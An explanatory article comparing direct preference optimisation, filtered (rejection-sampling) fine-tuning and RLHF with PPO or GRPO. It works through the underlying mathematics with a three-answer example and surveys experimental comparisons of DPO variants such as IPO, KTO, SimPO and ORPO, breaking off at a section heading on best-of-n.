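# Direct preference optimisation, filtered fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback compared

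## Learning from comparisons, filters and reward models

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), filtered fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are three ways of training a language model on judgements of its outputs. Each starts with a model that can already answer questions and tries to make good answers more probable. In RLHF, developers use a large set of human comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, which then scores new answers while the language model trains. DPO trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. Filtered fine-tuning discards the answers that fail some test and trains the model to imitate the rest.

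RLHF came first and takes the most resources. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced DPO, describes RLHF as complex and often unstable, since developers must train several networks and keep sampling answers from the model throughout. The other two methods are much easier to run. Researchers have long debated whether this simplicity has drawbacks and how large they are, and the answer depends on a small amount of shared mathematics.

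### Policies and judgements

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. For a given prompt, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over answers, called a policy in reinforcement learning. Training shifts probability from some answers to others.

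A real policy has too many possible answers to list, but an example with three, A, B and C, shows most of what matters. Suppose the starting model gives them with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and their true rewards, meaning how good they really are, are 0, 1 and 2. The model gives the best answer, C, least often, and its average reward is 0.6.

The usual first step is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good answers and adjust the model to raise the log-probability of each token in those answers. The model learns to imitate the answers, but the data contain no answers marked as bad. Developers normally keep a frozen copy of the resulting model as the reference model, against which they measure later drift.

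Judgements of the model's own outputs hold a different sort of information, and they come in three forms:

- A ranked pair records that someone saw two answers to the same prompt and preferred one.
- A pass or fail records whether an answer met a standard. The judge is often a verifier, such as a unit test for code or a check of the final answer in mathematics.
- A score puts a number on a single answer. It may come from a human rater or from a reward model.

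Scores are the richest of these, since they rank any pair and, with a threshold, give a pass or fail. Ranked pairs are attractive for another reason: people can make them where nobody could write down a rule. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, shows two explanations of the moon landing meant for a six-year-old. Picking the better one takes a moment; writing a formula for "suits a six-year-old" would be hopeless. (He also points out that much of the "human" feedback now comes from AI models. The algorithms are the same either way.)

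### From comparisons to a reward model

To learn from ranked pairs, one needs some account of how preferences arise. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of a judge preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

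In the example, a judge prefers C to B with probability σ(1), about 0.73, and C to A with probability σ(2), about 0.88. Under this model, judges sometimes prefer the worse answer, and they do so more often when the answers are close in quality. Adding ten to all three rewards leaves every preference probability unchanged, so comparisons can show which answer is better but not whether any of them is good.

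A reward model is usually a copy of the supervised fine-tuned model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Developers fit it to the comparisons by minimising, over all pairs of a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l,

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

When the two answers have equal scores, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the preferred answer leads by two points and rises to 2.13 if it trails by two. This is ordinary classification, in which the model predicts the preferred answer in each pair. According to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), reward models are usually trained for a single pass through the data because they overfit easily.

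### Reward minus a penalty for drift

One could now simply train the policy to score as highly as possible. The trouble is that the reward model is a guess, fitted to answers from one distribution, and a policy that moves far enough away will find places where the guess is wrong. RLHF therefore maximises

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The KL divergence is an answer's log probability under the policy minus its log probability under the reference model, averaged over answers drawn from the policy. Its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalises drift from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

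Take β = 1 in the three-answer example. A policy that always answers C earns a reward of 2, but its KL divergence is log(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats, so the objective comes to −0.30. Leaving the model untrained would have given 0.6. The best policy lies somewhere between, and an exact formula for it exists:

optimal probability of y = reference probability of y × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever makes the probabilities sum to one. For A, B and C the numerators are 0.50, 1.09 and 0.74. Dividing by their sum, 2.33, gives probabilities of about 0.21, 0.47 and 0.32. The mean reward is then 1.10 and the KL divergence 0.26 nats, for an objective of 0.84.

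B has the highest probability even though C is the better answer. C's probability has more than tripled, but it started at only 0.1, and the penalty keeps probabilities close to their starting values. Halving β moves the optimum to roughly 0.06, 0.33 and 0.61 for A, B and C, with a mean reward of 1.56 and a KL divergence of 0.92 nats from the starting model. The right value of β depends on how far the reward can be trusted.

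The sum Z can be computed by hand for three answers, but it has too many terms to compute when the answers include every possible paragraph of English. RLHF uses sampling to avoid computing Z, and DPO rearranges the formula so that Z cancels.

### PPO and GRPO

The sampling approach runs in a loop in which the current policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an update raises or lowers each answer's probability according to its advantage, which is how far its reward exceeded the expected reward. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the expected reward comes from a value function, another network, typically about as large as the policy, that learns to predict the eventual reward at every token. PPO also limits each update. Once an answer's tokens have become more than a set fraction more probable (or less, if the advantage is negative) than when the policy wrote them, the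 objective becomes flat and provides no gradient to move them further. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, removes the value function. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If a group of four were A, B, B and C, the advantages would be −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The *DeepSeekMath* experiments used groups of 64.

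Neither algorithm depends on where the reward comes from. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes GRPO with either a reward model or predefined rules. The rule-based version has become standard for mathematics and code, where researchers often drop the KL penalty too. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), for instance, uses a GRPO variant with rewards based only on answer correctness. It omits the penalty to encourage exploration and uses only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer, since identical rewards provide nothing to compare. Such training is reinforcement learning but not RLHF, and results from one do not necessarily carry over to the other, which researchers sometimes overlook.

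### What "without a separate reward model" means

In DPO, developers never fit a scoring network. They train the policy directly with the classification loss above, replacing the score with β times the log of the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. The policy therefore still defines an implicit reward. The penalty for drift also remains, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes this KL constraint as built in through the reference model.

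Filtered fine-tuning is harder to classify, because almost anything can serve as the filter. In *DeepSeekMath*, rejection-sampling fine-tuning keeps the answers whose final result is correct, so the filter is a verifier. Another method, Pref-FT, fine-tunes on the answers that won their comparisons, so the filter is a labeller's choice. In the recipe that Lambert's textbook treats as typical, the filter is a reward model trained on comparisons, as in RLHF. The policy generates perhaps 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, the reward model ranks them, and the developers fine-tune on the best.

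That last case only appears to contradict the phrase, because the reward model there just selects data and never supplies a gradient. Under PPO or GRPO, the size and sign of a score determine how much the update raises or lowers an answer's probability. A filter that keeps everything scoring above 1 treats answers at 1.1 and 2 identically, and an answer at 0.9 has no effect on training. Once the selection is over, the developers could delete the reward model without affecting training.

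### Sorting the methods

Two properties distinguish the methods better than their names do: whether they sample from the current policy and whether they push down the probability of bad answers. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) classifies training methods partly by these properties. *DeepSeekMath* makes much the same distinctions and adds GRPO.

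On-policy data are answers that the policy writes during training. Offline data are answers fixed beforehand, whether they come from the reference model, another model or people. The distinction depends on when the answers were written, so on-policy data need not include new human judgements. As Tajwar and colleagues stress, the reward model in RLHF learned from the same fixed comparisons that DPO uses, so on-policy training uses those earlier judgements to score new answers.

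Whether a method pushes down a particular output depends on its loss. In the example, any method that raises the probability of C must lower that of A or B, because probabilities sum to one. Imitating C does not specify which of them should fall, but a ranked pair of C over A, or a negative advantage on A, puts downward pressure on A in particular.

| Method | Samples from the current policy? | Pushes down bad answers? |
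|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on preferred answers (Pref-FT) | No | No |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, one round | No | No |
| Expert iteration (repeated rounds of filtering) | Yes, in batches | No |
| DPO | No | Yes |
| Online DPO (new pairs during training) | Yes | Yes |
| PPO and GRPO | Yes | Yes |

One round of rejection sampling counts as offline even though the model wrote every answer, because it wrote them before training changed it. Expert iteration addresses this by sampling again from the latest policy each round. The grid describes choices rather than fixed traits. In online DPO, for example, a developer keeps DPO's loss but feeds it new answers, which requires something to judge them while training runs.

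### Three positions and what divides them

Tajwar and colleagues observe that, in theory, all these methods seek the same optimal policy and would find it given full data coverage and unlimited computation. This slightly overstates the similarity for a hard filter, which has no β. The disagreement is about how the methods perform when data and computation are limited.

Rafailov and colleagues argue that the reinforcement-learning stage is unnecessary. If a simple classification loss leads to the same optimum, the sampling loop and extra networks are not needed. In their experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF with PPO.

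The case for filtering rests on the more modest claim that if a model already produces good answers often enough, we can select them and train the model to imitate them. Tajwar and colleagues, whose main results favour other methods, concede that offline imitation can work well when the best answers are already likely under the reference model. How likely they need to be depends on how many samples we can draw. In the example, C has a probability of only 0.1, but ten samples will include it about 65% of the time.

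Defenders of reinforcement learning reply that a policy should learn from its own current mistakes, with a reward that can grade answers no labeller has seen. Lambert's textbook cites several reports in which policy-gradient methods beat DPO and its variants, though only by "a hair", and still recommends that most practitioners start with DPO-style training on synthetic preference data. In his 2026 lecture, he estimates that DPO achieves roughly 80% or more of the final performance. Lambert defends reinforcement learning but has built many models with DPO, and his account makes the disagreement look narrower than the slogans do.

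Three points remain in dispute. The first is data efficiency, or how much each method improves a model with a given number of judgements. The second is over-optimisation, and whether dropping the reward model removes the danger of training against a flawed one or merely hides the flaws inside the policy. The third is drift from the base model, because β sets how heavily the objective penalises drift but does not by itself determine how far the model will drift in a real training run, or which of its other abilities will suffer.

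## The case for training directly on ranked pairs

RLHF uses sampling to search for the policy that best balances reward against drift from the starting model. Every policy is optimal for some reward function, and Rafailov and colleagues proposed rearranging the formula for the optimal policy to find that function. If we adjust the policy until its reward function fits the comparisons, we have the policy that RLHF was searching for.

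### From the optimal policy to a loss

The derivation starts from the optimum under the KL penalty:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π* is the best policy, π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) again makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

This is no use yet, because nobody can compute Z(x). But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. When we subtract one reward from the other, the two copies of β log Z(x) cancel:

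r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β log [π*(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π*(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]

The three-answer example shows the cancellation. With β = 1, the optimal policy gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.21, 0.47 and 0.32, against 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 under the reference model. The logs of those ratios are −0.84, 0.16 and 1.16, and the true rewards are 0, 1 and 2. Each log ratio is lower than the true reward by the same amount, log Z = 0.84, so the differences between log ratios equal the differences between rewards.

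The last step is to replace the unknown π* with the policy in training, π_θ. Write r̂(y) for the implicit reward, β log [π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula and maximising the probability of the recorded labels gives DPO's loss for one pair:

loss = −log σ(r̂(y_w) − r̂(y_l))

Computing it takes four log-probabilities, one for each answer under each of the two models, and no sampling.

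Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a reward of this form can represent the same preferences and optimal policies as a free-standing reward model. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy. Every such family of reward functions has a member of the form β log (π / π_ref), so DPO needs to consider only that member.

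### What each update does

The gradient of the loss is

−β × σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)) × [∇ log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l | x)]

Training moves against the gradient, so the bracket raises the preferred answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected answer's. The factor in front of the bracket, σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)), scales the update. This weight is the probability, under the current implicit reward, that the rejected answer beats the preferred one. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the weight is 0.5. The weight falls to 0.12 when the preferred answer's implicit reward is 2 higher than the rejected answer's, and rises to 0.88 when it is 2 lower. Pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly therefore get the largest weights.

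Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model can degenerate without this weight. The example suggests why. Suppose judges compare C with B a hundred times and C wins 73 times, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts for a reward gap of 1. Without the weight, every label counts equally, so the 46 extra labels for C keep widening its lead for as long as training lasts. With the weight, labels for C count less as its lead grows, and labels for B count more. When the lead reaches 1, the 73 labels for C each have a weight of 0.27 and the 27 labels for B each have a weight of 0.73, so the two sides balance and the lead stops at the true reward gap.

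The same thing happens to the other pairs, so B settles one point above A. These gaps determine the whole policy. Under the reference model, C is a quarter as probable as B, and C's one-point lead multiplies that ratio by e, to 0.68. B's one-point lead over A raises their ratio from 0.8 to 2.17. The only probabilities for A, B and C that satisfy both ratios and sum to one are 0.21, 0.47 and 0.32, which is the optimum that the RLHF formula gave. DPO reaches it without computing Z or fitting a separate network.

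That result depends on unlimited labels, comparisons that cover all the answers, a policy flexible enough to reach the optimum, and judges whose preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Real training meets none of these conditions completely, so the argument needs experimental support.

### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks. In the most tightly controlled one, GPT-2-large, a small model even then, had to continue the opening of a film review so that the review was positive. A sentiment classifier labelled the pairs and also served as the true reward, so they could measure each method's performance exactly. They made 22 training runs, including PPO with four limits on drift and DPO with four values of β. Every 100 steps, they recorded the average reward and the KL divergence from the reference model. Both matter because a method can often increase its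 reward by drifting further from that model.

DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence. It even beat versions of PPO that trained on the true reward, which was the classifier's score, including one with extra hyperparameter tuning. Those versions had no reward-model error, so their shortfall must come from the optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues point to noisy gradients. To reduce the noise, PPO needs a good estimate of the expected reward, which DPO doesn't require, and the value function that supplies this estimate can be hard to train. However, the experiment covers one easy task and doesn't show how a better PPO implementation would have done.

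The summarisation task used Reddit posts and human comparisons from earlier work, with a version of the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J already fine-tuned to summarise. GPT-4 judged each method's summaries against summaries written by people. DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57%, both at a sampling temperature of zero, where the model always picks its most probable next token. As the temperature rose, DPO's win rate fell much less than PPO's, which could drop to that of the base model. Fine-tuning on the preferred summaries alone barely improved on the starting model. DPO also had a higher peak win rate than best-of-n, which samples n answers and returns the one a reward model scores highest.

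Human judges supported the ranking, preferring DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with the judges on 67% of those comparisons, and the judges agreed with each other on 65%, so GPT-4 was about as reliable as a human judge, though neither was very reliable. When Rafailov and colleagues tested the same models on news articles, a kind of text neither had been trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%.

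The dialogue results are less convincing as a comparison with RLHF. The task used 170,000 conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset and the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Of the methods that need little compute, only DPO improved on the preferred answers in the dataset, and it roughly matched or beat best-of-n with 128 samples. But the only PPO model available was a public one, and Rafailov and colleagues could not get it to outperform the base model, so they used best-of-128 as a stand-in for PPO. They also noticed a slight decline in dialogue quality late in DPO training and asked whether it was an early sign of over-optimisation.

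DPO achieved these results with almost no tuning of β. That was enough to make the method popular, because it was also far cheaper.

### Why it is cheaper

Developers running PPO usually keep four networks in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function. DPO requires only the first two. Since the answers don't change during training, developers can compute the reference model's probabilities once, store them and then train with only the policy loaded. DPO also avoids sampling during training, which is slow because a language model writes one token at a time but can process all the tokens of an existing answer in a single pass. DPO training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with a different loss, so existing tools handle it with few changes.

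*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much compute offline methods can save. On grade-school mathematics problems with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, a variant of GRPO used 46 times as much compute as the best offline methods and scored slightly lower. With 1.5 billion parameters, the GRPO variant took about six times as long as supervised fine-tuning, but it reached 58% accuracy, compared with 49% for DPO.

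### What the main variants change

DPO's loss is short enough to alter easily, and researchers have done so dozens of times. Four variants come up most often.

| Method | Judgements it needs | What the loss rewards | Reference model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Ranked pairs | A larger lead for the preferred answer, with no upper limit | Yes |
| IPO | Ranked pairs | A lead of a fixed size | Yes |
| KTO | A good or bad label on each answer | Good answers above the model's average, bad ones below | Yes |
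| SimPO | Ranked pairs | A lead in average log-probability per token, beyond a margin | No |
| ORPO | Ranked pairs | Imitation of the preferred answer, plus better odds than the rejected one | No |

**IPO** (identity preference optimisation) addresses a mathematical weakness in DPO. In the C and B example, the 27 judges who favoured B kept C's lead from growing indefinitely. If every judge favours C, each increase in C's lead lowers the loss a little more. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that only an infinite reward gap fits such labels, so the optimal policy gives B zero probability, and the penalty for drift can't prevent this at any value of β.

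Unanimous labels are common in small samples. If 80% of people prefer C, three labels will all favour C about half the time, and a pair with only one label is always unanimous. In theory, RLHF faces the same infinite target. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that it avoids the problem in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which then underfits the labels and gives finite scores. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses the protection that this underfitting provides.

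IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

loss = (log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] − 1/(2β))²

IPO's loss is zero when the preferred answer's log ratio leads by exactly 1/(2β), and it rises equally for leads above or below that value. With β = 1 and a single pair, if 73% of labels favour one answer, its lead settles at 1 under DPO and 0.23 under IPO. At 99%, the leads are 4.6 and 0.49. At 100%, the lead grows without limit under DPO but stops at 0.5 under IPO.

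IPO's fixed lead controls the ratio between two answers, but *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that it does not keep either answer's own probability near its starting value. Both can fall together, as they can with DPO. The lead may also be too small to reverse the reference model's ranking, a case that *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) works out formally. In the example, C starts at a quarter of B's probability, and a lead of 0.5 raises it only to 0.41 of B's. IPO's loss is then zero, although the policy still favours the worse answer. This seems less of a flaw than it sounds, because the RLHF optimum with β = 1 also leaves B ahead of C, and a penalty for drift is supposed to have that effect.

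**KTO** (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) trains on single answers marked good or bad instead of ranked pairs. Ranked pairs are relatively scarce, while a product with a thumbs-up button collects single verdicts constantly. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) borrows from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gambles. In that theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point, feel losses more keenly than gains and are less affected by each further step away from that point. KTO takes an answer's implicit reward, subtracts a reference point (the implicit reward expected on average) and passes the result through an S-shaped curve. Separate weights set how much good and bad answers count. In DPO, the rejected answer in the pair acts as the reference point, so DPO can't train without it.

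Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO matched or exceeded DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, even when they made its data by splitting DPO's pairs into individually labelled answers. KTO also coped with up to 90% fewer good examples. A cruder method, an offline version of PPO that gave every preferred answer +1 and every rejected answer −1, performed as well as DPO on all but the largest model. However, none of these methods, including DPO, gained much over supervised fine-tuning alone on models of up to 7 billion parameters. The base models were weak by later standards, and Ethayarajh and colleagues expect that better ones would benefit more. They conclude that no loss is best everywhere. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) adds that KTO has an extra hyperparameter to tune and blocks the gradient through part of its loss, which could in principle harm convergence.

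**SimPO** (simple preference optimisation) removes the reference model. It scores an answer by β times its average log-probability per token and requires the preferred answer to lead by a margin γ:

loss = −log σ((β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w | x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l | x) − γ)

Here |y| is the number of tokens. The averaging matters because an answer's log-probability falls with every token. If each token has a probability of 0.5, ten tokens give a total of −6.9 and twenty give −13.9, while the average is −0.69 for both. DPO offsets this effect by subtracting the reference model's log-probability, but SimPO has no reference model. SimPO also has nothing that keeps the policy close to its starting point. *Explicit Preference Optimization* objects that developers can therefore never train with SimPO to convergence and must stop before the policy overfits.

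**ORPO** (odds ratio preference optimisation) also removes the separate supervised stage, so developers can go from a base model to a preference-trained one in a single run. Its loss is the sum of the usual imitation loss on the preferred answer and a second term, −log σ of the preferred answer's log odds minus the rejected answer's. The odds of an answer are its probability divided by one minus its probability. A coefficient λ sets the balance between the two terms.

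ORPO's single stage is convenient but can produce a weaker model. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with ORPO's original single stage, and again with a supervised stage followed by the odds term alone. They tested both models on AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline and a correction removes the advantage of longer answers. The single-stage model won 14.8% of comparisons and the two-stage model won 24.1%. A model trained with DPO, also in two stages, won 23.4%.

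### Whether the differences survive tuning

Papers that introduce variants of DPO usually claim to improve on it, but they use different models, data and tests, and DPO may get less tuning than the new method. Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight losses, including DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, starting from the same supervised models and training on the same pairs. To avoid favouring the newer methods, they searched over at least six values of β and four learning rates for each loss.

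The methods differed little on the Reddit summarisation task, where DPO won 91.2% of comparisons, IPO 91.4%, SimPO 91.6% and ORPO 90.2%. They were also statistically similar on harder instruction-following tests with a 3-billion-parameter model. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that after tuning, every method does about as well as DPO or worse. That slightly understates the alternatives' results. ORPO did best overall with the 8-billion-parameter Llama, and IPO and SimPO each led one test with Mistral 7B, though no variant led consistently.

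With both the 8-billion-parameter Llama and Mistral 7B, losses that train on the gap between two answers beat losses that treat each answer separately. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO all train on the gap, while the four other losses push each preferred answer up and each rejected answer down separately. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that separate pushes waste some of the model's capacity on raising or lowering the scores of all answers to a prompt together, which doesn't improve the ranking. KTO also scores answers one at a time, but it was not in their main comparison, so how it would rank after equal tuning is unknown. The test also used only paired data, so it could not show KTO's main advantage, which is that it can learn from data without pairs.

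Li reached a similar conclusion by comparing plain DPO with 19 alternatives on grade-school mathematics, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and five runs of each method. After correcting for multiple comparisons, Li found no alternative significantly better than DPO. SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 percentage points. With a 7-billion-parameter model, however, SimPO came first among the methods Li tested at that size, scoring 85.8% against 83.9% for DPO. Li attributes part of this reversal to SimPO's answers following the format that the marking program expected.

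These results deserve less weight than those of Gorbatovski and colleagues, because Li used default settings instead of tuning each method. SimPO and DPO both had a β of 0.1, although SimPO multiplies β by an average per token and DPO multiplies it by a sum over the whole answer. To meet Li's margin of 0.5, SimPO would have to make the preferred answer's tokens about 150 times more probable on average than the rejected answer's, which is not a sensible target. A method that was not significantly better in these tests could also still be better. ORPO scored 4.1 points above DPO, but the difference was not significant in the corrected test, so five runs per method could easily miss a useful gain.

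In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) made over 3,500 training runs with a 2-billion-parameter model and gave each algorithm the same tuning budget. DPO and IPO finished in the leading group, alongside GRPO, imitation of best-of-n samples and a simpler policy-gradient method. However, their version of DPO collected new preferences during training, so the result supports DPO's loss more than the offline recipe of 2023.

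Researchers still publish new variants with claims of clear gains. *ξ-DPO* (2026) reports a 12% relative improvement in win rate over AlphaDPO, another recent variant, on one Mistral model, but slightly worse results than AlphaDPO on one Llama model. It also reports consistently better results than the best that several rounds of careful tuning could get from SimPO. These are the inventors' own tests, and earlier variants looked just as promising until researchers tuned the competing methods equally well. For now, the better reasons to leave plain DPO are practical, such as having only thumbs-up data or too little memory for a reference model.

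## The case for fine-tuning on filtered outputs

Filtered fine-tuning requires only a way to tell good answers from bad ones, not ranked pairs. A model can improve by imitating its own outputs because the filter adds information the model lacks. If the model solves a problem on one attempt in five, for example, the filter identifies the correct attempt.

### From board games to mathematics

The idea comes from game playing. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) called it expert iteration and used it to train a network to play Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. The network, called the apprentice, picks a move almost instantly. The expert is a tree search that simulates thousands of games before each move, so it plays better but much more slowly. In each round, the apprentice plays itself to produce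 positions, the expert chooses a move in each position, and a new apprentice learns to imitate those moves. The new apprentice then guides the next search towards promising moves. In one test, a search guided by a trained network won 97% of its games against the same search without a network.

Researchers who adapted the idea to language models mostly replaced the tree search with repeated sampling and a check. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J a few worked examples and had it reason through problems with known answers. They fine-tuned it on the reasoning that led to correct answers, then repeated the process with the improved model. GPT-J reached 72.5% accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, compared with 73.0% for a fine-tuned model 30 times as large.

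Several versions followed in 2023. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) ran a single round with up to 100 samples per question and named the method rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT). In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) used a reward model instead of an answer check. They kept the highest-scoring of several answers to each prompt, fine-tuned on those and repeated. Reinforced Self-Training (ReST), by Gulcehre and colleagues, fine-tunes several times on each batch of samples while raising the score an answer needs to be kept. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) simplified ReST to a pass-or-fail check, called the result ReST-EM and applied it to Google's PaLM 2 models. *ReST-MCTS* (2024) again used tree search, guided by a reward model, to produce the samples.

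### The algorithm and its settings

Most of these methods follow the same loop:

1. Sample n answers to every training prompt from the current policy.
2. Check or score each answer, and discard those that fail.
3. Remove duplicates, and limit how many answers any one prompt can contribute.
4. Fine-tune on the remaining answers with the usual imitation loss.
5. Return to step 1 with the new policy, or stop.

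RFT stops after one round. *B-STaR* (2024) defines its objective as the log-probability of each answer multiplied by 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, which is supervised fine-tuning on only the correct answers.

The settings vary a good deal. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes rejection sampling as one of the most widely used and least documented methods in preference fine-tuning, with no canonical implementation.

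Sampling more answers per prompt yields rarer solutions, with diminishing returns. Singh and colleagues drew 32 answers to each problem in MATH, a set of competition problems, and 64 to each in APPS, a set of programming tasks. Yuan and colleagues beat supervised fine-tuning by about two percentage points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with only three samples per question. With 100, their 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model rose from 35.9% to 41.7%.

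Filtering with a reward model, unlike filtering with a verifier, requires choosing a score threshold. A fixed threshold may accept every answer to an easy prompt and none to a hard one. Keeping the best answer to each prompt avoids that imbalance, but it also means keeping a bad answer when all the answers to a prompt are bad.

Many correct samples are duplicates, so Yuan and colleagues kept only one solution for each distinct list of equations. Out of 100 samples per question, the 7-billion-parameter model produced about 53 correct solutions, but only about 5 were distinct. Training on all the correct solutions gave similar accuracy and took much longer. The number of distinct solutions predicted the gain in accuracy better than the number of samples did, which helps to explain why RFT left the 33-billion-parameter model's accuracy unchanged at about 54.5%. That model produced 89 correct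 solutions per question, but fewer than 3 were distinct. Pooling solutions from several models increased the variety and raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 49.3%.

Limiting the number of solutions per problem keeps easy problems from dominating the data. Singh and colleagues allowed at most 10. Without a cap, a problem the model solves 90% of the time would contribute about 29 of its 32 samples, and one it solves 10% of the time would contribute about 3.

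The last choice is which model each round of fine-tuning starts from. RAFT and ReST continue from the latest model, while STaR and ReST-EM restart from the original model and use the latest one only to generate samples. Singh and colleagues compared the two approaches and found similar accuracy on APPS, but restarting gave much better results on HumanEval, a coding test outside the training data. *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla, Du and colleagues, 2024) also found restarting crucial for the best performance.

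Developers who restart must decide whether to keep the data from earlier rounds. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) kept that data when the first samples came from a supervised fine-tuned model, but discarded the first samples when they came from a base model prompted with five examples, because too many contained faulty reasoning.

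### What an exact fit produces

Suppose that a fraction p of the reference model's answers to a prompt pass the filter. The answers that survive have the distribution

π_pass(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) / p if y passes, and 0 otherwise

The imitation loss is lowest when the policy matches the distribution of its training data. With unlimited samples and a flexible enough policy, one round of filtered fine-tuning therefore produces the reference distribution conditioned on passing. Every answer that the new policy can give is 1/p times as probable as before. Its log ratio is log(1/p) whichever answer it is, and the average is the same:

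KL(π_pass ‖ π_ref) = log(1/p)

In the three-answer example, suppose the filter keeps B and C, which have rewards of 1 and 2. Half of the samples pass, so the probabilities of A, B and C go from 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to 0, 0.8 and 0.2. The mean reward rises from 0.6 to 1.2, and the KL divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats. C is still a quarter as probable as B, because the filter keeps every sample of both.

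The pass rate p alone determines how far an exact fit to the filtered answers, π_pass, moves the policy from the reference model. The KL divergence is log(1/p), so a filter that passes 1% of answers moves the policy 4.6 nats. No policy that always passes can be closer to the reference model, because the divergence of any such policy q is log(1/p) plus KL(q ‖ π_pass), and the second term is never negative. The RLHF formula leads to the same policy if the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail and β, the weight on the penalty for drift, shrinks towards zero.

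When the true reward has more than two levels, a hard filter gives up some efficiency. The RLHF formula can reach the same mean reward of 1.20 with a KL divergence of only 0.37 nats, by keeping some probability on A and moving more of it to C. A softer filter can match this. If r_max is the highest possible reward, it accepts each sample with probability

e^((r(x, y) − r_max)/β)

With β = 1, this keeps every C, 37% of the Bs and 14% of the As. The samples kept are A, B and C in proportions 0.21, 0.47 and 0.32, which is the RLHF optimum. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) calls this a folklore result and explains that developers rarely use the method because a small β usually makes acceptance so rare that sampling becomes wasteful. They prefer methods such as best-of-n, which keep a fixed share of the samples.

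### How far best-of-n moves the policy

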